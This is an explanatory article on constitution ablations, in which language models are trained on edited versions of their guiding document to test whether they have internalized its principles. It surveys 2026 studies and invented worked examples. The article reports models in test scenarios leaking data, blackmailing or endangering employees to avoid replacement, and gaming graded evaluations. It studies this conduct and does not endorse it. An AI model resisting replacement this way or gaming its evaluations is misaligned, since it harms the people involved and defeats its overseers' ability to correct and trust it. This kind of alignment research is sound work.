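# Testing whether a language model has internalized its constitution by training it on altered versions

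## What the experiment compares and why one trained model is not enough

In AI development, a constitution is a document that sets out principles for how a language model should behave. Some developers call it a model spec. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains a comparable document for OpenAI's models. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe.

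A constitution ablation tests how a constitution's text affects a model's behavior. "Ablation" is the usual machine learning term for removing or altering one component to see what it contributed. The experimenter trains several models in the same way, changing only the version of the constitution, and measures how much their behavior differs. Each training condition, such as training with the original document or an edited one, is an arm of the experiment.

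A developer needs a comparison to tell whether a constitution shaped a model's behavior. For example, Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to tell even white lies, such as saying it loves a gift it dislikes, which many people think is fine. Suppose a developer trains one model on that text. A user shows the model a watercolor and asks for an opinion, and the model kindly points out that the perspective is off. When the user asks whether white lies are acceptable, the model quotes the principle almost word for word. The principle may have produced this candor, but the model went through several kinds of training, and any of them could have produced the same answer.

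### Where the honesty could have come from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. That text includes etiquette columns, art criticism and novels about liars, so the model may lean towards or away from candor before any training on a constitution. This lean can matter a good deal later. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a report on Anthropic's own safety training, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that where such training leaves gaps, a model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of an AI in a similar story. In one of their tests, a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

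Midtraining comes after most of pretraining and before any training on chat or tasks. Developers can use it for synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which is next-token training on machine-written articles, memos, stories and similar texts that convey chosen content. For example, a magazine article might describe an AI that tells a novelist her second act drags, and explain why the AI's developers wanted it to be frank. Training on such documents can teach a model the content of a constitution as knowledge about the world and about itself.

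Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on demonstrations, which are example prompts with model responses, such as a user's short story and a fair critique of it. Demonstrations alone can change a model's behavior a lot. Kutasov and colleagues tested models on honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to pursue its goal unethically. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined a similar temptation cut the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions about ethics in the prompt and removed the instructions before training, which reduced the rate to about 3%.

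In another of their datasets, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. As the last step in making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. The rate of misconduct was 1% with that step and 19% without it. So a model can learn much of what a constitution requires without training on any documents about it.

Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the grader marks down flattery, the model will flatter less, regardless of what it has learned about principles. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Alignment improved even in the baseline model, which had not trained on any constitutional documents.

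All these routes lead to the same verdict on the watercolor but to different behavior in other situations. One reason OpenAI gives for its models departing from its spec is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. For example, a model that learned "criticize pictures when asked" from demonstrations may still reassure a user about a hopeless business plan.

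### Recitation and internalization

Recitation is stating or endorsing a principle when asked, whether or not the model acts on it. For example, a model recites when it is asked about white lies and answers "no, not even about a gift." Internalization means that a principle learned in training guides the model's conduct in new situations, without anyone quoting it in the prompt. If a user shares a business plan with thin market research, mentions that his savings are riding on it, and asks whether the research looks solid, a model that has internalized honesty tells him it is thin. A model could easily reject white lies when asked and still fail to tell him, and a model could also be reliably frank without being able to state any rule about it.

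The example has to fit the principle. The honesty section of Anthropic's constitution covers only sincere assertions, so role-play or a persuasive essay that a user has requested does not count as lying. A test that asked the model to draft a gushing thank-you note for an ugly vase would wrongly record the note as a lie.

Kutasov and colleagues name a key risk of SDF, that a model will recite its constitution without internalizing it, but they also offer evidence against it. Across a set of experimental models, the ones that recalled the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions and on a test that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The researchers infer that the models had "somewhat" internalized the content. That seems reasonable, but the correlation is weak evidence. The models differed in the number and mix of documents they had trained on, and more text about a well-behaved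 AI could improve recall and conduct independently. Testing whether a particular principle affected a model's conduct requires changing that principle.

### The effect of an edit

Call the two versions of the document A and B. Train *n* models on each, and let *Y*(A, *i*) be the score of the *i*-th model trained on version A, for example the percentage of test conversations in which it gives its honest opinion. Then, with everything else fixed,

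$$\text{effect of the edit} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y(A,i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y(B,i)$$

In an invented example, version A forbids white lies, version B allows them when they spare someone's feelings, and the experimenter trains four models on each. The A models score 90, 86, 92 and 88 percent on candor, a mean of 89. The B models score 71, 64, 69 and 68, a mean of 68, so the effect of the edit is 21 percentage points. If the B models had averaged 88, the effect would be one point, and most of the candor would have to come from something both groups share. A developer with only one honest model, trained on version A, has a single value of *Y*(A, *i*) and can't calculate the effect of the edit.

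The formula averages over models because training runs differ by chance. Each run has a random starting point, called a seed, so two runs on the same document can produce somewhat different models. Asking one model more questions measures that model more precisely, but gives no information about how another run would have turned out.

The two texts should differ as little as the question allows. The 2026 paper *Constitutional Value Potentials* provides a useful example. Its two versions of a constitution differ only in the clause that ranks one value of a pair above the other, and the surrounding clauses stay the same for a given wording and order.

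"Everything else" is a long list:

- the pretrained model from which all arms start;
- the number, length and kinds of training documents, and the model and instructions that produce them;
- the replay data, meaning ordinary pretraining text that the experimenter mixes in to preserve general abilities;
- the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate;
- the demonstrations, and the tasks and graders in reinforcement learning;
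- the test questions, the prompt around them and the judge that scores the answers.

Anthropic has published its constitution, so a model pretrained on recent web text may already have been trained on version A, which would contaminate the B arm from the start. Kutasov and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by using models whose pretraining predated the publication of their blackmail scenario.

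*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of how strictly the rest of training can be held fixed. The researchers used a generator to write short first-person reflections based on a constitution, about 53 tokens each, and inserted them into roughly a tenth of the pretraining documents. One arm was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining and another only in midtraining. The early arm kept the document order of the untreated baseline. The late arm got the same annotated documents again at the end but learned only from the reflections in them, so both arms learned from exactly the same set of tokens. For a further arm meant to exclude harmful documents, the researchers left those documents in the batches and switched off learning on them, to keep the batches matched.

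Despite these controls, the arms were not perfectly matched, because the late arm read each annotated document twice. Every arm, including the baseline, also normally received the same fine-tuning demonstrations, which came from a generator that had access to the constitution. The constitution therefore influenced the baseline too, and the gaps between arms measure what the reflections added to the effect of those demonstrations.

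Anyone planning an ablation must therefore decide which training stages to change, because developers use one constitution in several. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) lists example interactions, response rankings and guidance for particular scenarios among the training data that Anthropic generates with its constitution. An experimenter can swap the document in SDF alone and keep the demonstrations and graders identical, which isolates the effect of the documents. Or the experimenter can regenerate everything from version B, which estimates what would happen if the company rewrote its constitution. Both designs are legitimate, but their results may differ a lot. If the experimenter swaps only the documents and keeps demonstrations that follow version A on the point at issue, a small effect does not prove that the text has no effect, because the demonstrations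 will have pulled the B arm back towards A.

### Why editing the prompt is a different experiment

Two constitutions can also be compared by pasting each into the prompt of the same finished model and seeing how the answers change. This takes much less compute than training a model on each, but it tests instruction-following, since the text influences the answers only while it is in the prompt.

Research on prompting makes use of this. *Reflect* (2026) tests models on constitutions with principles they had not been fine-tuned to follow, and has GPT-4.1 score each response from 1 to 5 on each principle. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to reason from whatever principles it receives, by pairing each training prompt with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool. Such a model might behave very differently depending on whether version A or version B is in the prompt.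 That difference would be evidence of how well the model follows a constitution in its prompt, but not of which principles, if any, it acts on when the prompt contains none.

In a constitution ablation, the test prompt contains neither version of the constitution, for either arm. Prompts can still help to make the training data. For example, Kutasov and colleagues put ethical instructions in the prompt to generate training data and then removed them, so any influence left at test time had to be in the trained model. A prompted comparison is also a decent pilot. If a capable model gives the same answers when prompted with A and then with B, the test questions may not test the principle at all, and it is better to find that out before paying for training.

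### From Constitutional AI to training on documents

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which brought the word "constitution" into the field, used its principles to produce responses and rankings for training, and did not train models on the constitution's text. The researchers began with a model that would help with nearly anything and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. The model then criticized its own answer against a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and rewrote it. The researchers repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model chose the better of two responses according to a principle. Those choices were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

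Bai and colleagues valued their method partly because it let developers change the objective without collecting new human labels. This also makes ablations practical, since developers can automatically generate a new training set from an edited constitution. The team ran an early comparison of constitutions and found that changing the number of principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores of the revised answers. But a model wrote those answers with a principle in its prompt. The team did not train a separate model on each constitution, so the finding is about prompting rather than training.

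Anthropic says it has trained Claude models with Constitutional AI since 2023, and that the constitution has since become more central at several stages. Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, was the first production model trained on documents about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues report using their techniques on every production model since then, including Opus 4.5. Anthropic released an updated constitution on 21 January 2026. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), staff had earlier called it the "soul" doc.

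The research that followed in 2026 mostly varied whether and when a model is exposed to a constitution's content. Kutasov and colleagues compared models with and without constitutional documents. Minder and colleagues varied the timing and found that early exposure led to better results than late exposure on unfamiliar moral dilemmas, by about 4 percentage points in a small model and 19 in a larger one with more training. In May, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) varied the text itself in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about different specs, then on identical demonstrations, and repeated the training with four seeds.

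## Choosing what to remove, reword, reverse or explain differently

Researchers had compared whole constitutions before 2026. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They turned the statements with the broadest support into a "Public" constitution and used it to train a model with Constitutional AI. They trained a second model on the "Standard" constitution that Anthropic was using for Claude, and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds.

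The two models scored almost identically on knowledge and arithmetic. The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a common test. It was also more willing to answer some contentious questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

This comparison can't show which principles caused the difference, because only about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. For example, bias about disability fell comparatively far, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the Public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain it. That is plausible, but the Public constitution also put more weight on impartiality. To tell whether accessibility was responsible, they would have had to train another model on the Public constitution without its accessibility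 principle.

A year earlier, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) had run a narrower comparison in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They trained two preference models to give lower scores to responses that showed any of five traits, such as a stated desire for power. Both were trained on the same questions and responses, but the model that picked the better response in each pair used principles about the particular traits for the first preference model and general principles about what is best for humanity for the second.

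On some tests the general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones. But when the test was about an AI insisting on having its own identity, the preference model trained on general principles favored the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suspect that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity.

The labeler may well have used the text about power when it had it, but it could also work out from its own training that a power-hungry AI is bad for humanity, so replacing the text changed little. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes, in discussing the experiment, that a model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data. The same can happen when an experimenter edits a single principle.

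### Four edits to one principle

Suppose a constitution contains this invented sentence: "The assistant does not tell white lies, because people need accurate information to make good decisions." An experimenter can edit it in four ways:

- Deletion removes the sentence and leaves the rest of the document alone.
- A paraphrase keeps the meaning: "Even a small, kind falsehood is off limits for the assistant, since nobody can choose well on bad information."
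- A reversal recommends the opposite: "The assistant tells white lies to spare people's feelings, because kindness matters more than accuracy in small things."
- A changed reason keeps the rule and replaces the explanation: "The assistant does not tell white lies, because flattering people is a way of looking down on them."

The table gives the expected result of each edit, compared with models trained on the original sentence. It assumes that nothing else in training teaches the model about white lies.

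| Edit | The model internalized the text | The model only recites the text | The model acts from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | It tells more white lies, including in new situations | Its conduct stays the same, but it stops quoting the rule | Its conduct stays the same, and so does most of what it says about white lies |
| Paraphrase | Its conduct stays the same, and it may state the rule in the new words | Its conduct stays the same, and it may state the rule in the new words | Nothing changes |
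| Reversal | It tells white lies to spare feelings, including in new situations | It defends white lies when asked, but tells no more of them | Its conduct stays the same, and so does most of what it says about white lies |
| Changed reason | Its conduct changes only where the two reasons recommend different things | It gives the new reason when asked, but its conduct stays the same | Its conduct stays the same, and so do its explanations |

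A model that only recites its constitution must get its conduct from somewhere else, often pretraining, so the last two columns predict the same conduct. An experimenter who measures only conduct can't tell these two cases apart, because they differ in how the model answers questions about white lies.

The paraphrase should not change conduct in any column, so it is a useful baseline. If the paraphrase lowers candor by six points and deletion lowers it by seven, most of deletion's apparent effect could come from changing the wording.

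Changing the reason for a rule matters most where the rule leaves something open. The rule against white lies, for example, doesn't specify how much criticism to volunteer. Suppose a man shows the assistant the speech he gave at his daughter's wedding last spring and says he won't be giving another, so no decision depends on the assistant's opinion. A model that internalized the reason about decisions might not mention a weak joke, while one that internalized the reason about flattery might point it out. If both models treat the speech the same way, there's no sign that the reason affected their behavior, even if each gives the reason it was trained on when asked.

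### Checking that an edit does only what it should

Paraphrasing a principle can easily change its meaning. *C3AI* (2025) used a language model to turn 185 statements into instructions for choosing between two responses. When the researchers checked the instructions by hand, 88.5% needed no changes. One of the others was to choose the response that "seems like a friend", when it should have been to choose the response that makes the assistant seem like one. In an ablation, an error like this would replace the principle with a different one instead of rewording it.

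Readers can help catch such errors by scoring each version without knowing which is which. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) compares pairs of opposed constitutions and used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the readers. They gave the constitution for a virtuous agent 7.5 to 8 points for virtue ethics and at most 1 on a rubric called "Natural Slave". The constitution for a subordinate agent got 2 to 3 points for virtue ethics and 9 on the "Natural Slave" rubric. For the white lies example, readers could score how strictly each version forbids such lies. The original, the paraphrase and the version with a changed reason should get about the same score, and the reversal should get a very different one.

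A reversal should also be narrow. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, one clause puts protecting people from harm above finishing the user's task, and its reversed version puts the task first even if some risk remains. The researchers wrote each clause in three wordings and arranged the clauses in five orders, which helps show whether a result depends on one phrase or position. It's better to write what the assistant does than to negate the old rule, because models can learn negated statements poorly, as *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) mentions.

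Changing the reasons given for rules is the hardest edit to isolate. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on three constitutions that share five rules. Under these rules, the model should favor America, prefer certain cheeses, tell the truth, avoid causing harm and not game its evaluations. The first constitution gave no reasons. In the second, the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them. The third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, the model should refuse dangerous requests because other countries won't adopt American AI they can't trust.

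Under the third constitution, the model's opinion of a foreign cheese would improve if production moved to Wisconsin, while under the second, its preference would stay the same whatever happened to the cheese. When asked to explain their preferences, the models trained on these two constitutions each gave the reason they had learned. But models trained on the three constitutions behaved similarly on tests of harm and honesty, and Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the reason made little difference.

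The result fits the "only recites" column for the reasons, but it is weak evidence. The experiment had only one training run per constitution. All three constitutions also recommend the same answer to most questions about harm or honesty, so a model could take its constitution's reason seriously without behaving any differently. Questions like the one about Wisconsin would be a better test. The third constitution is also several times as long as the first and includes a defense of its verdict on each of the twelve cheeses, so even a large difference in behavior could have come from the extra detail rather than the reasons.

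### When deletion changes nothing

Few published studies delete one principle and retrain the model, and none yet seem to reverse one. As a control, Khursheed and colleagues started with a version of the constitution that gave no reasons, removed only the section on avoiding harm, and trained a model on the result.

The researchers tested the models on harmful requests disguised as math problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8.1% of them. Training on the constitution with the harm rule reduced this to 0.3%. Training without the rule reduced it to 0.3% in one measurement and 0.7% in another, so deleting the rule made almost no difference. They then rewarded the models for answering the disguised requests. Training on the constitution had made the models slower to learn this, but they were about as slow when the harm rule was left out of that training. The researchers infer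 that the slowdown did not come specifically from that rule.

The models trained with the rule may still have learned from it, because their conduct could be overdetermined, meaning that two or more sources would each have been enough to produce it. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b to refuse harmful requests, and the model gave no harmful answers when the same requests were not disguised. In the main pipeline, gpt-oss-20b also wrote the demonstrations for the next stage of training, so its existing habits could have returned through the data. Practice in applying the other four rules may also have made the model examine every request more closely. Any of these could keep harmful answers rare after the rule is removed, even if the rule alone would have done the same.

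Deleting a principle measures what it adds when everything else stays in place. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes the equivalent for a single training example, called leave-one-out influence, which is how much the model's error on a test case changes when the example is removed and the model is retrained. For a constitution *C* that contains a principle *p*, the effect of deleting *p* is *Y*(*C*) − *Y*(*C* \ {*p*}), the average score of models trained on *C* minus the average for models trained on *C* without *p*. If the score is 89 with both the rule and demonstrations of candor, and stays at 89 when either one is removed, then the effect of deleting either one is zero.

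A score near the end of its scale causes a similar problem. *MedConstBench* (2026) scored ten language models on medical ethics under four constitutions. Beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, started near the top of the scale and barely moved under any constitution. Autonomy and justice started lower and moved the most. So an experimenter should test the starting model before choosing a principle to delete, and pick one that the model follows only some of the time.

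The test questions need the same attention. Minder and colleagues built a set of 217 questions that a small model not trained on their constitution could not reliably answer. One question is about how to persuade a neighborhood to compost. The right answer is to share real data about landfill and let households decide, but another option, written like a cheerful community notice, shames people by comparing them with their neighbors. The small model chose correctly in two of six attempts.

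Training can make a difference on such questions. But the researchers also discarded revised questions that a more capable model could not answer without the constitution, because they wanted the right answer to follow from the scenario. This makes the questions fair, but a capable model might still answer them correctly after the experimenter deletes the principle.

If deleting the guidance on white lies changes nothing, the natural next step is to reverse it. A model trained without that guidance can still learn how to treat white lies from pretraining. A reversed document recommends white lies, which conflicts with the model's other sources. A drop in candor would then show that the text matters. If candor stays the same, the other sources may be outweighing the text, and the experimenter can remove them one at a time, for example by leaving out demonstrations in which the assistant gives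 frank opinions.

### Principles that overlap or rank one another

Other parts of the constitution may teach the same behavior as a removed principle. Huang and colleagues point out that the word "harmless" appears six times in the Standard constitution, so deleting one principle that uses it would leave plenty of text on the subject. Rules also overlap in the constitutions in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, where the rule against gaming evaluations requires the model to admit when it can't complete a task, and the honesty rule requires it to report failed work plainly. A model trained without the honesty rule would still learn from documents about admitting failure.

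Deleting both principles, as well as each one separately, reveals the overlap. Suppose a constitution has a rule against white lies, *p*, and a general principle of honesty, *q*. In an invented example, the average candor scores are:

| | With the general principle | Without the general principle |
|---|---|---|
| With the rule against white lies | 90 | 88 |
| Without the rule against white lies | 89 | 62 |

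Deleting the rule costs one point when the general principle is there and 26 points when it isn't. The difference between those two effects is the interaction:

$$[Y(C) - Y(C \setminus \{p\})] - [Y(C \setminus \{q\}) - Y(C \setminus \{p,q\})] = 1 - 26 = -25$$

A large negative number means that either text can largely substitute for the other. An experimenter who deleted only one text at a time would have found effects of one and two points, and might have concluded that the constitution did not affect the model's candor.

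Parts of a constitution can also overlap logically, so that a deleted rule still follows from the remaining text. The constitution that derives its rules from loyalty to America says the model could reconstruct every principle by asking what serves America. If a model learned to do that, deleting the harm rule should make little difference. Khursheed and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting the rule from the constitution that gives no reasons.

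Deleting a principle can change how a reader understands the ones that remain. Suppose the constitution has a rule against white lies and also asks the assistant to spare people needless hurt. Alongside the rule, the kindness principle is advice about tone, so the assistant should tell a novelist gently that her second act drags. Without the rule, a model might read the kindness principle as permission to say that the second act is wonderful. Candor would then drop because the kindness principle has a new meaning. That drop would be a real effect of the deletion, but not a measure of how strongly the model held the deleted rule. A second deletion arm that also removes the kindness principle would help to tell the two explanations apart.

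Rankings make a constitution harder to edit. If a clause ranks honesty above kindness and the experimenter deletes the honesty principle, the clause refers to something the document no longer explains. Deleting the clause too makes the edit larger. Reversing a ranking can create a contradiction. Suppose a constitution ranks safety above honesty, honesty above helpfulness, and safety above helpfulness. If the experimenter reverses only the last ranking, no order satisfies all three. A model trained on that text might behave erratically, and the experimenter could mistake this for a weak effect of the reversal.

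An experimenter who reverses one rule can keep the edit small by leaving the others in place, but has to check that none of them contradicts the reversed rule. This takes some care with the longest constitution in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, which has twelve priority rules. When a constitution doesn't rank its principles, as with the Public constitution, the model has to settle conflicts between them itself. Deleting a principle then removes one side of every conflict it was part of, so the model's behavior may change on questions that seem to have little to do with that principle.

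### Dependence and internalization

Suppose that deletion works as hoped, and average candor falls from 89 to 68 over several runs. This shows that the model's conduct depends on the text, but not yet that the model internalized the principle, since the text could have affected conduct in other ways.

The model might have learned to be frank only about paintings, it might be copying franker demonstrations if the experimenter generated those from the constitution too, or it might have become harsher in general. Asking the model about an excellent watercolor would test for general harshness, because a merely harsh model would criticize the painting even though an honest response would be praise.

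Results from Khursheed and colleagues show why the choice of test situations matters. They trained gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that included a rule against ever gaming an evaluation. The trained models cheated less than the original on short written tasks that reveal an exploitable grading method, such as a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". But they cheated about as often as the original on programming tasks with tests that contradict the instructions. A researcher who looked only at the thank-you notes might have concluded that the models had internalized the rule. Because the comparison is with the original model, it can't show whether the improvement on the written tasks depended on that rule. Testing this would require training a model on a version of the constitution without the rule.

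Evidence for internalization is stronger when several results agree. The effect should appear in situations unlike those in the documents and demonstrations. Reversing the rule should move the model's behavior in the opposite direction from the original, while rewording it should leave the behavior unchanged. If changing the reason also changes how the model treats the wedding speech, the results are hard to explain as copying from frank examples. But a model that follows the rule rigidly might not respond to the reason, so the absence of this last effect is not strong evidence against internalization.

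### Real principles and invented rules

An invented rule avoids many of these difficulties because pretraining is unlikely to have taught it. Suppose a constitution says that the assistant names a river before giving bad news, which ordinary models don't do. If a model trained on this constitution mentions the Danube before telling a user that his sourdough starter is dead, it must have learned the habit from the experimenter's training data, and deleting the rule should make the habit disappear.

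Baines and colleagues built two fictional settings on this idea. One is a shipping world with its own Charter, and the other is "Python 4", a programming language in which every line ends in two semicolons. An appendix describes what went wrong and is also useful for work with real principles.

Even in an invented setting, models had existing preferences that affected the results. In the shipping world, a model had to choose between the crew that the Charter favored and the cheapest one. The researchers adjusted the prices until the control model, which had not been trained on the Charter, chose each about equally often. Someone testing white lies could similarly vary how much the truth would hurt until the starting model lies about half the time.

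The two motives were also harder to separate than the researchers expected. Their first Charter did not always determine which crew should get the job, and when it didn't, models picked the cheapest crew. Concern for cost therefore influenced choices that should have depended only on the Charter. The researchers discovered this by testing trained models, and they recommend writing easy test cases in advance. For white lies, one might be a user asking whether a plainly misspelled word is spelled correctly.

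Another mistake was to treat success at a task as evidence that a model had adopted a rule. With more midtraining on Python 4, models solved more programming problems, including some whose reference solutions used rules that the later demonstrations had left out. But the models had found workarounds that avoided those rules. Similarly, a user's business plan might improve after a conversation in which the assistant never admitted that the original was bad, so the experimenter has to score the candor itself.

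Baines and colleagues also advise trying SDF on a publicly available chat model first, to see whether a model can learn the setting at all. They skipped this on their first attempt and wasted their time and computing time.

A compromise is to use real subjects on which the starting model has no strong preference. Khursheed and colleagues included the rules about cheese and America partly for this reason. The original gpt-oss-20b rarely chose the listed cheese or the American company, while the trained models almost always did. The effect of training was harder to see for the rules about honesty and harm, because the original model already partly followed them.

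Tests with invented rules can show that a training method teaches behavior from a text, but not that a particular model's honesty came from its constitution. A model has read a great deal that is connected to honesty and almost nothing connected to a habit of naming rivers, so it may learn the two quite differently. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that studying how midtraining interacts with a model's existing leanings is in some ways more realistic.

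It therefore makes sense to put an invented rule in the same constitution as the real principle and delete each in turn. If the model stops naming rivers when the river rule is deleted but stays candid when the rule against white lies is deleted, the training method works, and the candor probably has another source. If the model never names a river in any arm of the experiment, the method may not be teaching conduct from the text, and an unchanged candor score is very weak evidence about honesty.

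## A worked case: the same demonstrations with different stated reasons

Suppose a model trains on chat transcripts in which the assistant says it prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model could learn to prefer affordable things, American things, or cream cheese itself. The transcripts fit all three preferences, so they don't determine what the model will prefer when choosing a car or a painting. Li and colleagues tested whether documents about the model's spec could determine this.

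For this ablation, the researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences but different reasons for them. One spec explained the preferences by affordability, the other by pro-American values. The researchers generated documents about each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on each set. They used the base model, which has completed pretraining but hasn't learned to chat. Then they trained both copies on the same cheese transcripts.

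The researchers tested the models on other subjects. They measured how often each model preferred the cheaper of two unfamiliar items, in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, and how pro-American its opinions were on economic and cultural questions. The model with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items, and the model with the American documents endorsed more pro-American positions.

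Models trained on the documents and then on general instruction data, with no cheese transcripts, showed the spec's value less strongly in the new areas than models trained on both the documents and the transcripts. The results are averages over four seeds.

The two models had the same starting point and demonstrations, so the difference between them must come from the documents. Khursheed and colleagues found little effect from changing the reasons, but their constitutions mostly recommended the same answers on harm and honesty. Li and colleagues asked about things like the price of a painting, where one spec's reason implies an obvious answer and the other's is barely relevant.

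A simpler explanation, though, is that the American documents contain a lot of pro-American text, which might make a model more patriotic whether or not it also learns to like cream cheese. In that case, the model would have become more patriotic without learning patriotism as the reason for its cheese preferences.

### Repeating the cheese experiment on six models

Baines and colleagues investigated this by repeating the experiment on six models, as closely as they could without some of the original data and scoring code. They trained one version of each model on the affordability documents, one on the American documents and one on neither. They then fine-tuned each of these with and without the cream cheese transcripts, which gave six versions of every model.

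The documents could matter in two ways. They may shift the model's values on their own, which the researchers call generic spillover, or they may change what the model learns from the demonstrations. The second should produce a positive interaction between the two kinds of training. As with two overlapping principles, the interaction is the documents' effect on a trait when demonstrations follow, minus their effect when no demonstrations follow.

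In an invented example, a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 50% with the documents only, 45% with the demonstrations only and 70% with both. The documents add 25 percentage points when the demonstrations follow and 10 when they don't. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 15 points (0.15).

Baines and colleagues found the following interactions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

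| Model | Affordability | Pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 (−0.083 to 0.003) | 0.160 (0.110 to 0.210) |
| Gemma | 0.115 (0.069 to 0.162) | 0.043 (0.004 to 0.081) |
| OLMo | −0.008 (−0.056 to 0.039) | 0.092 (0.049 to 0.136) |
| Qwen | −0.025 (−0.068 to 0.018) | 0.020 (−0.029 to 0.069) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 (0.139 to 0.260) | 0.010 (−0.032 to 0.052) |
| Granite | 0.084 (0.039 to 0.129) | 0.062 (0.019 to 0.106) |

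Six of the twelve values are clearly positive, one is marginal, and the other five are compatible with zero. The researchers conclude that they have strong evidence of spillover and only weak evidence that the documents change what models learn from demonstrations.

That seems fair, but the evidence, though weak, isn't negligible. All six results for pro-American values are positive, and the averages across models are about 0.05 for affordability and 0.06 for pro-American values. Baines and colleagues had only one training run per condition, so chance may explain some of the inconsistency between models.

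The Llama results are the hardest to reconcile with the original finding, because Li and colleagues used a Llama model too. The American documents interacted with the demonstrations more strongly in Llama than in any other model. But on affordability, Llama did no better with the documents and the cheese transcripts than with the transcripts alone. Perhaps the transcripts alone suggested thrift, since cream cheese is cheaper than most of the alternatives.

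The interaction can be positive even when the demonstrations weaken the trait. Adding the cheese transcripts to the American documents made OLMo less pro-American, but the interaction was still positive because the transcripts reduced the trait even more in the version without documents.

Spillover is still an effect of the text, so an experimenter who only wants to know whether the choice of document changes the finished model's conduct can compare the two specs directly and ignore the interaction. But spillover isn't enough to show that the model learned the stated reason *as the reason for* the demonstrated behavior. To test that, the experimenter would compare the two specs twice on the same test, once with the cheese transcripts and once without. If the gap in pro-American opinions is just as large without the transcripts, they added nothing to it. Both arms of this comparison train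 on documents, whereas the version without documents in the reproduction differs from the others in more than the stated reason.

### Does training on a spec reduce misconduct?

Li and colleagues also tried their method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from its messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

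The spec for this experiment gives advice about self-preservation. It explains how fear of termination can distort a model's judgment, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage the model to accept that parts of its existence won't last. The demonstrations were short conversations, each with one message and one reply, so none resembled a long task with tools and a hidden temptation.

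The researchers compared their method with a version of deliberative alignment, an earlier technique that trains a model on responses that include written reasoning. They borrowed only its supervised fine-tuning stage, so their figures don't measure how well the full technique works. Baines and colleagues later tested the released models again. The table gives the rates of misconduct that each team measured for two open models from Alibaba:

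| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, retested | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 67.4% | 54% | 50.9% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 47.9% | 14% | 14.0% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 3.3% | 7% | 10.7% |

Adding the documents to the demonstrations made a very large difference on Qwen2.5 and a modest one on Qwen3, where the gain was seven points in the original test and about three in the retest. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. The documents also helped when the demonstrations contained no written reasoning, and on both models that combination did better than demonstrations with reasoning but no documents.

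More demonstrations could partly replace the documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many demonstrations with the documents as without them to reach a similar rate of misconduct. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 almost stopped misbehaving with or without the documents. An experimenter who compared two specs using that many demonstrations would probably find no difference. This part of the study used one seed.

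The misconduct experiments test whether the method helps by comparing models that trained on documents about a single spec with models that didn't. The improvement could come from the spec's argument about ends and means, from its Buddhist ideas, or just from reading a great deal about an AI that behaves well. Patriotic opinions about cheese have no practical use, but the cheese experiment does measure the effect of a spec's content, because both models trained on documents about a spec and only the content differed. To measure that effect on misconduct, the researchers could train another model on a spec that leaves out the Buddhist material, or on one that defends self-preservation.

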